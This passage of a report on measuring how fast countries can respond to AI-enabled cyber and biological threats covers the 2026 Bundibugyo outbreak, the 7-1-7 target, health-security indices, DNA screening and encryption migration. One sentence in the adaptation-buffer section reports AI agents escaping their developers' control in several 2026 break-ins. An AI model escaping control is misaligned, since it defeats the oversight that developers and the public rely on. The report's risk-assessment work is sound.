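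The outbreak then shrinks only if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose the average is 1.6 without any response. If tracing and isolation prevent 45 per cent of infections, it falls to 0.88, and new cases per round of infection drop from 100 to 28 after ten rounds. If they prevent only 30 per cent, it falls to 1.12, and new cases per round rise from 100 to 311 over the same period. A fairly small loss of capacity can thus turn a shrinking outbreak into a growing one.

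### The same virus in two countries

In May 2026, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) confirmed cases of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Zaire species of Ebola. The outbreak was natural, but its different outcomes in the two countries show how much the harm from one pathogen can vary.

The first known Congolese patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April, according to Akem and Oben's *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026). A regional laboratory tested the first samples on 30 April, but the results were negative. The standard testing machine could not detect the Bundibugyo species, according to NPR's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026). The national laboratory in Kinshasa found the virus on 14 May, 20 days after the health worker fell ill. By then it may have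 been spreading for two or three months, according to projections in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that 400 to 800 people might have caught it by 17 May.

Uganda traced its earliest case to 8 May. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* reports that a community leader alerted health officials on 14 May and that they had completed their first response actions by 16 May. Uganda's Ebola outbreak ended on 27 August after 42 days without a new case, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026). The country had 20 confirmed cases in all. The DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

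The totals exaggerate the effect of speed, because Uganda began with a few imported cases while the DRC already had hundreds, many of them in areas with armed conflict. The average number of people each case infected is a fairer measure. Fifteen of Uganda's 20 patients caught the virus in the DRC and 5 caught it in Uganda, so each case led to an average of 0.25 new infections inside the country, well below the 1 needed to sustain an outbreak.

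Uganda was slower in 2022, when it took about six weeks to detect an outbreak of another Ebola species, according to *The geography of waiting*. Of 43 early patients, 26 had first gone to private clinics, which had weak links to the national surveillance system.

Confirmed cases in the Congolese outbreak have grown roughly linearly since the summer. The country had 1,000 by 24 June, according to *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*, and WHO counted 5,794 by 26 August. The total rose by about 76 cases a day between those dates and by about 69 a day from then until 2 December. The response may have slowed the spread, but daily confirmed cases would also level off if laboratories could test only a limited number of samples a day. An assessor should check the number of tests before concluding that control has improved.

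The two countries' experience also shows what each part of public-health capacity contributes.

| Capacity | What it affects | Evidence from the 2026 outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | How soon somebody reports the outbreak | A community leader raised the alarm in Uganda 6 days after the earliest case |
| Laboratory confirmation | How soon staff know which disease it is | On 27 May, 126 of the 774 samples collected in the DRC were still awaiting a test |
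| Contact tracing | How many infected people staff can isolate before they infect others | Congolese teams recently followed up 79 to 84 per cent of contacts, against a target of 95 per cent |
| Protective equipment | Whether health workers catch the disease and pass it on | Health workers made up 16 of the first 125 confirmed cases in the DRC |
| Hospital capacity | What share of patients survive | About half of the DRC's confirmed patients had died by 2 December |
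| Vaccines and treatments | How many people can catch the disease, and how ill they become | Neither country had an approved vaccine or specific treatment |

The testing failure is the most relevant to AI. A laboratory test detects only the pathogens its designers chose, so an unfamiliar or deliberately altered pathogen might also produce a series of negative results. A country that relies on one machine for surveillance needs a quick way to send puzzling samples to a laboratory that can identify unknown pathogens.

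### The 7-1-7 target

The 7-1-7 target gives countries a standard way to time their response. Somebody should detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence and notify the responsible health authority within 1 day of detection. Within another 7 days, health officials should complete seven early actions:

- start an investigation or send a team
- analyse who is ill and assess the risk
- confirm the cause in a laboratory
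- begin treatment and infection control in health facilities
- begin protective measures in affected communities
- inform and involve the public
- set up a way to coordinate the response

Uganda met all three parts in 2026, taking 6 days, less than 1 day and 2 days. For a disease that is not normally present, timing starts when the first linked patient develops symptoms, so investigators usually have to work out that date afterwards.

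Most outbreaks miss the full 7-1-7 target. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The 7-1-7 Alliance, which helps countries use the target, analysed a larger group of events in *From 18 countries to yours* (2025).

| | Bochner and colleagues | 7-1-7 Alliance |
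|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks or other events | 41 | 148 |
| Countries | 5 | 18 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 62% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 75% |
| First actions complete within 7 days | 49% | 47% |
| Met all three | 27% | about 28% |

These percentages are not national averages, because officials in the five-country study picked events that represented their main risks and had enough data. This probably left out some of the most poorly recorded outbreaks.

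Detection took a median of 6 days in that study, just inside the target, but a quarter of the events took 19 days or more and one took 157. If cases doubled every 4 days, an outbreak that took 19 days to detect would be almost ten times as large as one that took 6. In 80 per cent of events, officials began at least one response action within a day of notification. Finishing all the actions was much harder, especially for outbreaks of diseases such as measles and polio, where it took a median of 31 days even though vaccines exist.

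In both studies, detection was slow mainly because health workers did not suspect the disease, and the response was slow because money, staff or supplies were not available. The 7-1-7 Alliance found inadequate resources for the early response in 30 per cent of outbreaks, low awareness or clinical suspicion in 28 per cent, and delays in laboratory confirmation in 27 per cent. Most obstacles to detection arose in communities and health facilities, but the largest share of obstacles to notification and response arose in district and provincial offices. A ministry that spends only on its national emergency centre would therefore leave many of these obstacles in place.

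*How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026), also from the 7-1-7 Alliance, covers 1,680 outbreaks, 1,415 of them in Thailand. Studies in four of the five countries reported that patients waited too long before seeking care, a problem that better hospitals or laboratories would not fix by themselves. Familiarity with the hazard also seems to help, since Zambia met the full target in 60 per cent of its cholera outbreaks but only 33 per cent of those involving mpox or unfamiliar hazards. Coordination problems delayed nearly two thirds of cholera responses elsewhere, according to the alliance's *7-1-7 data insights*.

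Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, applied stricter limits to 83 outbreaks that African countries reported in 2024. They found that countries detected 40 per cent of the outbreaks within 3 days, notified 73 per cent within 1 day and began to respond to 59 per cent within 2 days of notification. They count an outbreak as detected when the first patient reaches a health facility, even if nobody there recognises the disease, so their median detection time of 4 days probably understates the true delay.

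The 7-1-7 target measures what people did in a real event, whereas ratings such as the Global Health Security Index mostly measure the capacities a country has on paper. But an outbreak can keep growing after the first response actions are complete. When a response only just meets all three parts of the target, the outbreak has lasted 15 days, and if cases double every 4 days, it has grown about 13-fold. An assessor who uses 7-1-7 results as the response time needs to add the time that tracing, isolation and treatment take to work.

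### The 100 Days Mission

New vaccines usually arrive long after an outbreak begins. In 2021 the G7 backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The Bundibugyo outbreak tested how close the world is to that goal.

WHO declared the Bundibugyo outbreak an international emergency on 17 May 2026, 12 days after health officials alerted it to the first cases. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, the declaration took 138 days. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, then issued its first contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India then took 14 days to make enough of one vaccine's active ingredient for the first trials. Researchers gave volunteers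 the first doses of experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in West Africa.

On day 100, there was no approved vaccine, and CEPI needed another $128 million to keep the work on schedule. A trial to test whether vaccines prevent the disease began in October with Ervebo, which protects against the Zaire species. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus joined the trial on 30 November, day 197, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Early development was unusually fast, but the world missed the vaccine goal by a wide margin.

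Testing came closer. *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* notes that WHO listed the first molecular test for the virus for emergency use on 2 July, 46 days after declaring the emergency. But the virus had been known since 2007, so developers could have prepared a test years earlier. The *2025 Implementation report Visual summary* (2026) from IPPS, the mission's secretariat, had already listed poor access to patient samples, fragmented regulation, weak supply chains and a lack of finance among the barriers to new diagnostics.

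Even a vaccine that met the 100-day goal could not contain a fast outbreak by itself. If cases doubled every 4 days, they would double 25 times in 100 days, so the disease would run out of people to infect before the vaccine arrived. If tracing and isolation lengthened the doubling time to 25 days, cases would grow only 16-fold in those 100 days. An assessor should therefore give a country little credit for access to future vaccines unless it can slow an outbreak in the meantime. Delivering vaccines also takes local staff, and Lurie and Kelland say that surveillance and contact tracing in the DRC were too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout.

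### What AI adds to the hazard

AI could make deliberate outbreaks more frequent by helping people do laboratory work they could not otherwise manage. Models score well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to recognise mistakes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet.

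The AI models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. About 5 per cent of those with AI did so (four people), against nearly 7 per cent of those without (five people). With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the results of individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chances.

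The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than those of mid-2025. It tested novices, so it didn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist. It left out some of what an attacker would need to do, such as obtaining restricted materials or avoiding the police.

Developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would justify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 that May. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, argues that open-weight models would soon match its abilities without such safeguards. Adler, who used to lead tests of this kind at OpenAI, concedes that few people want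 to commit such an attack and that laboratory materials may be a bigger obstacle than knowledge. The failure to rule out danger is a good reason not to rely on a trial of older models, though it is not evidence that AI has enabled an attack.

An assessor can convert this uncertainty into detection time. If AI made deliberate outbreaks 1.4 times as frequent and cases doubled every 4 days, a country would need to detect each outbreak about 2 days sooner to keep the expected total number of cases at detection the same. If AI made them 2.6 times as frequent, the country would need to detect each one about 5.5 days sooner. A country that now takes 19 days might manage that, but one that already takes 6 days would have to detect each outbreak within about half a day. This calculation covers only frequency, but AI might also help somebody make an outbreak spread faster or kill more people.

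### How AI can help health services

Software can search news reports, clinic records and laboratory results for unusual illness, but an early signal helps only if somebody acts on it. On 30 December 2019, an automated system called HealthMap flagged a report of pneumonia in Wuhan but rated the event as only moderately serious. About half an hour later, ProMED, a network of human experts, published a more detailed alert that gave health officials more to act on.

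AI can also speed up the early design of treatments. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub reported that a team of AI agents had helped design 92 small antibody-like proteins against the virus that causes COVID-19. In laboratory tests, two bound better to recent variants. But a protein that binds to a virus in a laboratory is far from an approved treatment, and trials, manufacture and delivery caused much of the delay in 2026.

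The causes of past delays suggest how much AI could do for the rest of the response. Officials in the five-country study named 129 obstacles. By a rough count, AI might help with the 24 that involved low awareness among health workers, failures to report or slow data entry. A better model would do little about another 32, which involved a lack of funds, staff or protective equipment, or places that teams could not easily reach. AI might help interpret a test, but it can't detect a virus if nobody has collected a sample or the laboratory has no suitable test.

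A country that claims AI has improved its disease surveillance should show that the time from first symptoms to an official alert has fallen since it introduced the system. The number of alerts is weaker evidence, because false alarms take up the time of investigators who would have to respond to a real outbreak.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some companies that make DNA to order for research and medicine screen the orders. They compare the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This can help prevent an outbreak, but it doesn't speed up the response once people are ill. Screening matters more as AI improves, because it can stop someone who has acquired the knowledge to cause an outbreak but not the material.

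Governments differ on whether sellers must screen. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. A US framework from the same year applied to buyers with federal research funding, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

Screening by only some sellers protects less than it seems to. Suppose sellers that screen handle 80 per cent of orders and catch 95 per cent of dangerous ones. If attackers chose sellers at random, 24 per cent of their dangerous orders would get through. An attacker who looks for a seller that doesn't screen would almost always succeed, perhaps by ordering from another country. An assessor should therefore judge this protection by the seller with the weakest screening that will ship to the country, as well as by the country's own rules. Even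 strict rules at home don't protect a country from an outbreak that starts elsewhere and crosses its borders.

### Health funding and international rules since 2025

Some recent changes should make responses faster. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, took effect in September 2025. They created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. The United States rejected the amendments. Countries also adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but could not sign it until they had negotiated an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting products. WHO has made the 7-1-7 target part of its work programme, and the Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness in poorer countries, uses it to measure results, according to *Implementation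 of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*.

Funding cuts, however, make outbreaks harder to detect and control. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, dismissed many staff at its disease-control agency and left WHO in January 2026. WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed. A UNICEF official warned in the Oman Observer's *UN warns of cracks in global immunisation system* that cuts have also considerably weakened outbreak surveillance. Countries submitted 18 national immunisation surveys for 2025, down from 50 a year earlier, so officials know less about where people lack protection.

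*The cost of blind spots* argues that USAID's closure weakened outbreak detection, and gives the Bundibugyo outbreak as an example. This is plausible, because responses are slower without the kind of staff, transport and laboratory work that aid paid for. But the outbreak alone can't show how many days of delay the cuts added. The standard Ebola test would have missed this species even with US funding, and Uganda, which had also relied on that funding, still detected its first case within 6 days.

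The cuts make older evidence less reliable. The five-country study of 7-1-7 covers events up to 2022, and many of the laboratories and surveillance teams involved may have lost staff since then. A reviewer should ask for the dates of at least one outbreak from 2026 and find out who now pays the people who detected it.

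## Measuring and comparing the response capacity of countries

Uganda's response to Ebola is direct evidence of how well the country handles that hazard. Most countries have no such record for AI-enabled attacks, so an assessor often has to estimate their capacity from indicators that are easier to measure, such as the number of hospital beds per person or the share of computers with current patches.

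### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to organise such indicators for AI risks. An assessor who uses it works through four steps:

1. Choose a risk. Gandhi and colleagues worked on two, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. They considered adding loss of control over AI, but thought the available definitions were too undeveloped for assessing a society's capacity to deal with it.
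2. List indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity for that risk.
3. Find data, whether from public statistics, questionnaires for local officials, expert judgement or a mix of these.
4. Interpret the results, for instance as a total score or a label such as "high readiness".

They tried the framework on Australia, partly because they expected the data to be public. The table gives some of their results.

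| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 97.1% of people use the internet; 30.5% of businesses with 10 or more employees had cyber incidents, against an average of 19.5% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 |
| Coping capacity | A national response centre that operates day and night; 1.8 million software developers on the website GitHub | Full marks for real-time disease surveillance; 2 of 6 Queensland hospitals in a survey had held relevant training in the past year |
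| Adaptive capacity | Top tier in an international cybersecurity index; 15% of government entities met required practices in 2024 | Second in the world for oversight of research that others could misuse, with a score of 50% |

Two results on Australia's adaptive capacity for cyberattacks differ because they measure different things. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, places Australia in "role-modelling", the top tier of its Global Cybersecurity Index, which mainly measures national commitments such as laws, strategies and response teams. Yet only 15 per cent of Australian government entities met the cybersecurity practices required of them. This second figure measures what individual agencies do, and is much more useful for judging how quickly they could respond.

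Ranks can mislead in a similar way, because a country can rank high and still have little protection if most others are unprepared. Australia ranked second in the world for its oversight of research that others could misuse, but it got only half marks and did not require sellers to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Gandhi and colleagues couldn't tell whether Australia's capacity was adequate, because they had not defined an adequate level of resilience or collected comparable data for other countries. Their firmest findings were that Australia might improve its medical stockpiles, its screening and training for chemical and biological attacks, its agencies' cybersecurity practices, and its cyber workforce.

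An assessor can judge a country's capacity against the hazard instead of against other countries. In the earlier two-country example, where harm doubled every 2 days, a country had enough capacity if it reliably responded within about 27 days, whatever its rank. Few of the indicators in the table can be converted into days, though, so the framework is better for finding weak points than for estimating response time.

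Some of the indicators are also ambiguous. A high share of businesses with cyber incidents may partly reflect good detection. The number of GitHub developers is used as a proxy for the number of security professionals, although most programmers don't specialise in security. One entry is a B minus that the AI model Claude gave Australia's health plan for chemical and biological incidents after comparing it with a NATO standard.

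### Extending the framework to companies

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. They reversed its question to ask how a company's choices affect society's ability to withstand failures. Four of their 16 indicators concern vulnerability, such as how much an agent may do without human approval. Four concern coping capacity, such as whether anyone can halt an agent and repair the harm. The other eight concern adaptive capacity and include incident disclosure and outside testing.

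They tried these indicators on Microsoft by searching 21 public documents for 306 keywords, then reading the results and keeping 142 passages. They found many passages about logging what agents do, verifying agents' identities and testing capabilities. They found little about disclosing incidents, and no commitment to emergency shutdowns or to compensating people whom agents harm. Coverage was weakest where a commitment would conflict with the company's commercial interests.

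This method measures what a company publishes, not what it does. A company could improve its result by writing more, while one that can stop a faulty agent within minutes might do badly because it keeps the procedure private. The results also depend on the coder's judgement. Simons and colleagues report that the documents contain no discussion of rapid intervention, but under that heading they list software checks that detect and stop risky actions, which another coder might have counted. They leave to future research whether independent coders would agree, and whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents. Until someone does that research, a reviewer can use the 16 indicators as a list of questions to ask a company, but should not treat the results as a measure of its response capacity.

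### How an index turns indicators into one score

Gandhi and colleagues did not combine their Australian results into a single number. INFORM, a joint initiative of the European Commission and humanitarian organisations, including UN agencies, does this for 191 countries. Its Risk Index covers humanitarian crises and disasters, not AI, but an index of AI risk could use the same method. It scores each country from 0 to 10 on three dimensions, with higher scores meaning more risk, and takes the cube root of their product:

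risk = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

Suppose two countries both score 6 for hazard and exposure. If the first scores 2 for vulnerability and 2 for lack of coping capacity, its risk is the cube root of 24, or 2.9. If the second scores 6 and 7, its risk is the cube root of 252, or 6.3.

Multiplying the scores makes the risk zero whenever any dimension is zero, so perfect coping capacity would cancel even the worst hazard. That can't be right for an attack that kills people before anyone can respond. The three dimensions also have equal weight, so halving any one of them lowers the risk score by 21 per cent.

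A good score on one dimension can also hide a very bad score on another. A country that scores 6 for hazard, 1 for vulnerability and 10, the worst possible score, for lack of coping capacity gets a risk of 3.9. A simple average would give 5.7. INFORM reduces this problem at lower levels of the index, as Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024) explain in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*. Where it multiplies indicators together, it first reverses their scores so that the worst ones count for more.

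The second country's final score is about 2.2 times the first's, but the score does not measure the amount of harm. If harm grows exponentially, the gap in harm could be far larger.

Indicators also need to suit the hazard. INFORM counts internet users and mobile-phone subscriptions towards coping capacity, because connected people are easier to warn and help in a disaster. But Gandhi and colleagues count internet use as a vulnerability, because a society that relies on digital services has more to lose from a cyberattack. An assessor who used INFORM's coping score for a cyber assessment would therefore give countries credit for internet use that makes them more vulnerable.

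Lagüera González and Smallenbroek found that INFORM's scores change little under different weights, formulas and ways of filling in missing data, but that many of the natural-hazard indicators have little connection with the final score. Such an audit can show that an index summarises its data consistently, but not that countries with better scores cope better in an emergency.

### Testing an index against COVID-19

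The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers make that second check. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published it in October 2019, about two months before the first reports from Wuhan. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms and "risk environment", which includes the effectiveness of government and public trust. The United States had the highest score, 83.5.

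Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that the volume of travel from China explained when countries detected their first COVID-19 case far better than the index did. They studied the 26 countries that had found cases imported from China by 20 February 2020. The best-prepared group found their first case a median of 26 days after 31 December 2019, compared with 30 days for the middle group and 27 for the least prepared. These medians are weak evidence because the least prepared group had only two countries.

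Haider and colleagues also compared scores with deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Better preparation should mean fewer deaths, so a useful index should have a negative correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. They found an *r* of 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended to have more reported deaths. The Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment within WHO's monitoring system, also had a positive correlation, with an *r* of 0.37. After they adjusted for age and other differences, neither measure significantly predicted deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most published tests had similarly poor results.

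Timing explains some of this, since a test that ended in the first summer of the pandemic would have given the opposite result from one that ended a year later. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 across major EU countries and Britain early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021.

Under-reporting also affects these comparisons, because well-prepared countries count more of their dead. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries reported 74.6 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan African countries 8.8 per cent. After adjusting for under-reporting, age and income, it found that a 10 per cent higher index score was associated with a 15.7 per cent lower death rate in roughly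 the first 100 days.

Age can distort the comparison just as badly. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, compared 183 countries by excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They divided each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at American rates:

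mortality ratio = excess deaths / sum over age groups of (US death rate × population)

Suppose the US excess death rate is 10 per 1,000 for people over 65 and 0.5 per 1,000 for everyone else. Two countries each have a million people and 1,600 excess deaths. In the first, 20 per cent of people are over 65, so US rates would produce 2,400 excess deaths, and the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.67. In the second, only 3 per cent are over 65, so US rates would produce 785, and the ratio is 2.04. The second country did about three times as badly, although the same share of its people died.

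This adjustment changed the correlation across the 183 countries from 0.11 to −0.39. The new correlation is in the expected direction but accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between countries. The result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported deaths. Researchers from NTI, which helps produce the index, co-wrote the study, as the GHS Index website notes. Their involvement makes independent tests more valuable, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

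Of the index's separate indicators, government effectiveness had the strongest correlation with lower mortality, at −0.60. The indicator for emergency response operations had almost none, at −0.03, and the one for exercising response plans had a weak and statistically insignificant correlation of −0.12. The index may therefore have measured how well a country is governed better than it measured some of the abilities that matter most in assessing response capacity.

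A country's index score may partly reflect its wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi et al., 2026) followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024 and found that those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were examined separately, the link weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies had both higher scores and fewer excess deaths, so wealth may explain part of the link across all 59 countries. However, splitting the countries into two groups also makes a modest real effect harder to detect. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) also found a strong link between mortality and national income, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

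Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that higher scores on the index still predicted fewer excess deaths after they controlled for income and corruption, but only outside islands. They estimated that a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect 26.7 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere. Boyd and colleagues think islands had fewer deaths because they could control their borders, which the index largely did not measure. Border control would not help against an attack over the internet.

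The index seems somewhat useful for predicting how a country will fare in a pandemic, but probably much of that is because it reflects wealth and the quality of government. If two countries are similarly rich, a score a few points higher gives little reason to expect a faster response.

Cybersecurity and AI-readiness indices require at least as much caution. Gandhi and colleagues found no cybersecurity index that published useful scores for its separate indicators, so an assessor can't easily see what produced a country's total score. AI-readiness indices mostly measure things other than response capacity. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, which mainly affect how well a country can adopt AI. A country that adopts AI quickly may also be more exposed when AI systems fail.

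### Choosing the evidence and spotting a bad assessment

Indices are only one of four main sources of evidence about a country's capacity.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Resources, laws and institutions in many countries | Institutions may not work in practice, and scores partly track wealth | Choosing which countries and weaknesses to examine first |
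| Exercise | Whether people can carry out a plan | The organisers choose the scenario and may make it too easy | Finding faults before an emergency |
| Measured response times, such as 7-1-7 results | How long real responses took | Events that nobody noticed are missing, and most events are small | Estimating response time |
| Past emergency | How the whole system worked under pressure | Emergencies are rare, and staff and funding may have changed since | Checking the other three |

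If a country's index score and its recent response times disagree, the response times should normally count for more. A country with a poor score that has repeatedly contained outbreaks within days has given stronger evidence of its capacity than a country with a high score and no record. But the response times have to be for a similar hazard, since a good record with cholera doesn't show that a country can restore a hospital's computers.

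The clearest sign of a bad assessment is that it counts plans as performance. It may give a country credit for having an emergency centre without recording when staff last used it or how long they took to respond. The near-zero correlation for emergency response operations during COVID-19 shows that such credit can be a poor guide to performance.

Old data is another warning sign, even when most of the data is recent. More than half the data in INFORM's 2024 index came from the previous three years, and less than 2 per cent dated from before 2014. But the oldest data included many countries' scores under the Hyogo Framework, an international plan for reducing disaster risk that ended in 2015, and those scores bear directly on coping capacity. A reviewer should therefore check the dates of the most important indicators, not just the average age of the data.

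Averaging can also hide gaps in the data. INFORM has no adult literacy rate for Luxembourg, so it averages the other communication indicators. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek point out that this has the same effect as giving Luxembourg a literacy rate of 95 per cent, the same as Malaysia's. The error is harmless there, but the same method could give a country a good cyber score if its hospitals install patches slowly and nobody has measured the delay.

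They also warn against putting one index inside another, because the same fact may then count twice. Gandhi and colleagues took Australian figures for vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity from the Global Health Security Index, so an error in that index could affect all three.

Finally, a national average can hide a weak region. Suppose a country has ten provinces, nine of which detect an outbreak in 5 days while the tenth takes 40. The average is 8.5 days, and if cases double every 4 days, an outbreak grows about 4-fold in that time. But if an outbreak is equally likely to start in any province, the expected growth before detection is about 105-fold, nearly all of it because of the slowest province. INFORM has a separate method for comparing risk within a country or region. An assessor who has only national figures should at least ask for the slowest province's response time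 and whether the national government could send help there before the outbreak spread.

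## Comparing the time needed to prepare with the time available

A country that responds too slowly today may still have time to improve before attackers get a dangerous capability. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability. She doubts that governments can keep a given capability from spreading for long, and she argued in 2025 that they should use the buffer to prepare.

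Defenders can use the leading models during the buffer, but many of Toner's examples of preparation need no AI. Governments could warn the operators of power grids and water systems about coming attacks and help them change their security practices. They could also stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these examples only as sketches.

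Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to delay wide availability, for instance by keeping the most advanced models private and releasing open equivalents months or years later. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities sooner, so preparation can start earlier. In 2025, she thought the forecast was already clear for models that can help novices create known pathogens, so governments should start preparing at once.

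She also accepts that buffers may fail if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive within a few years. For example, if a new threat appears every four months and a security team needs six months to prepare for each, the team falls two months further behind every time.

Toner does not apply the idea to loss of control over AI systems. Societies have often adapted to criminals' use of new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people. An AI agent can also escape its developer's control before anyone else has access to the model, as happened in several of the 2026 break-ins. In that case, the delay before public release gives outsiders no time to prepare.

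### Testing whether preparation will finish in time

Preparation is sufficient only if defenders finish before attackers have the capability:

s + P < B

Here *B* is the time until attackers have the capability, *P* is the time needed to put defences in place, and *s* is the delay before defenders start. If a hospital group takes 2 months to approve a budget and 6 months to replace old equipment, it needs 8 months. If attackers will have the capability in 5 months, the group will be exposed for 3 months. A forecast that let the group start 3 months earlier would close the gap, and so would a 3-month delay in the capability's spread.

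The comparison has to account for how much both times vary, because defenders can often be late even if they need less time than attackers on average. Suppose preparation takes defenders 5 months on average, with a standard deviation of 2 months, and attackers need 6 months on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 months. On average, defenders have a month to spare, but if both times are independent and roughly normal, they will be late about a third of the time.

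### Mosca's inequality and the switch to new encryption

Cryptographers have an older version of this test. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Michele Mosca, a researcher in quantum computing, argued in *Cybersecurity in an Era with Quantum Computers* (2015) that an organisation should worry if:

x + y > z

In this inequality, *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the organisation needs to switch to new encryption, and *z* is the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. The inequality includes *x* because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

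Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years, needs 8 years to switch to new encryption, and expects the old encryption to fail in 15. The secrecy period and the switch add up to 28 years, so the hospital is 13 years short. Even an overnight switch would not protect records that attackers have already copied. If the records had to stay secret for only 5 years, the total would be 13 and the hospital would be safe, with 2 years to spare.

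The switch to quantum-resistant encryption is slow. NIST asked for candidate methods in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set 2035 as the target for completing the switch. Organisations have to find every place where they use the old encryption, including in equipment they can't easily update.

AI made the available time less certain in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published mathematical results found by an internal Claude model, including a new quantum attack on some problems related to the replacement standards. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue switching. On 3 December,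 NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it remained confident in its standards.

Officials were more worried about other, unpublished discoveries that affect encryption now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that these discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In Mosca's terms, such discoveries may reduce *z*. If *z* fell from 15 years to 10, the hospital that needs only 5 years of secrecy would no longer be safe. An improved attack on the new standards could instead increase *y*, because organisations might have to replace their encryption twice.

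A delay of a few months between the leading models and their open equivalents helps little with a defensive project that takes a decade. Defenders have to start such projects before the dangerous capability exists, so Toner's second method, earlier forecasting, matters much more than delaying a release.

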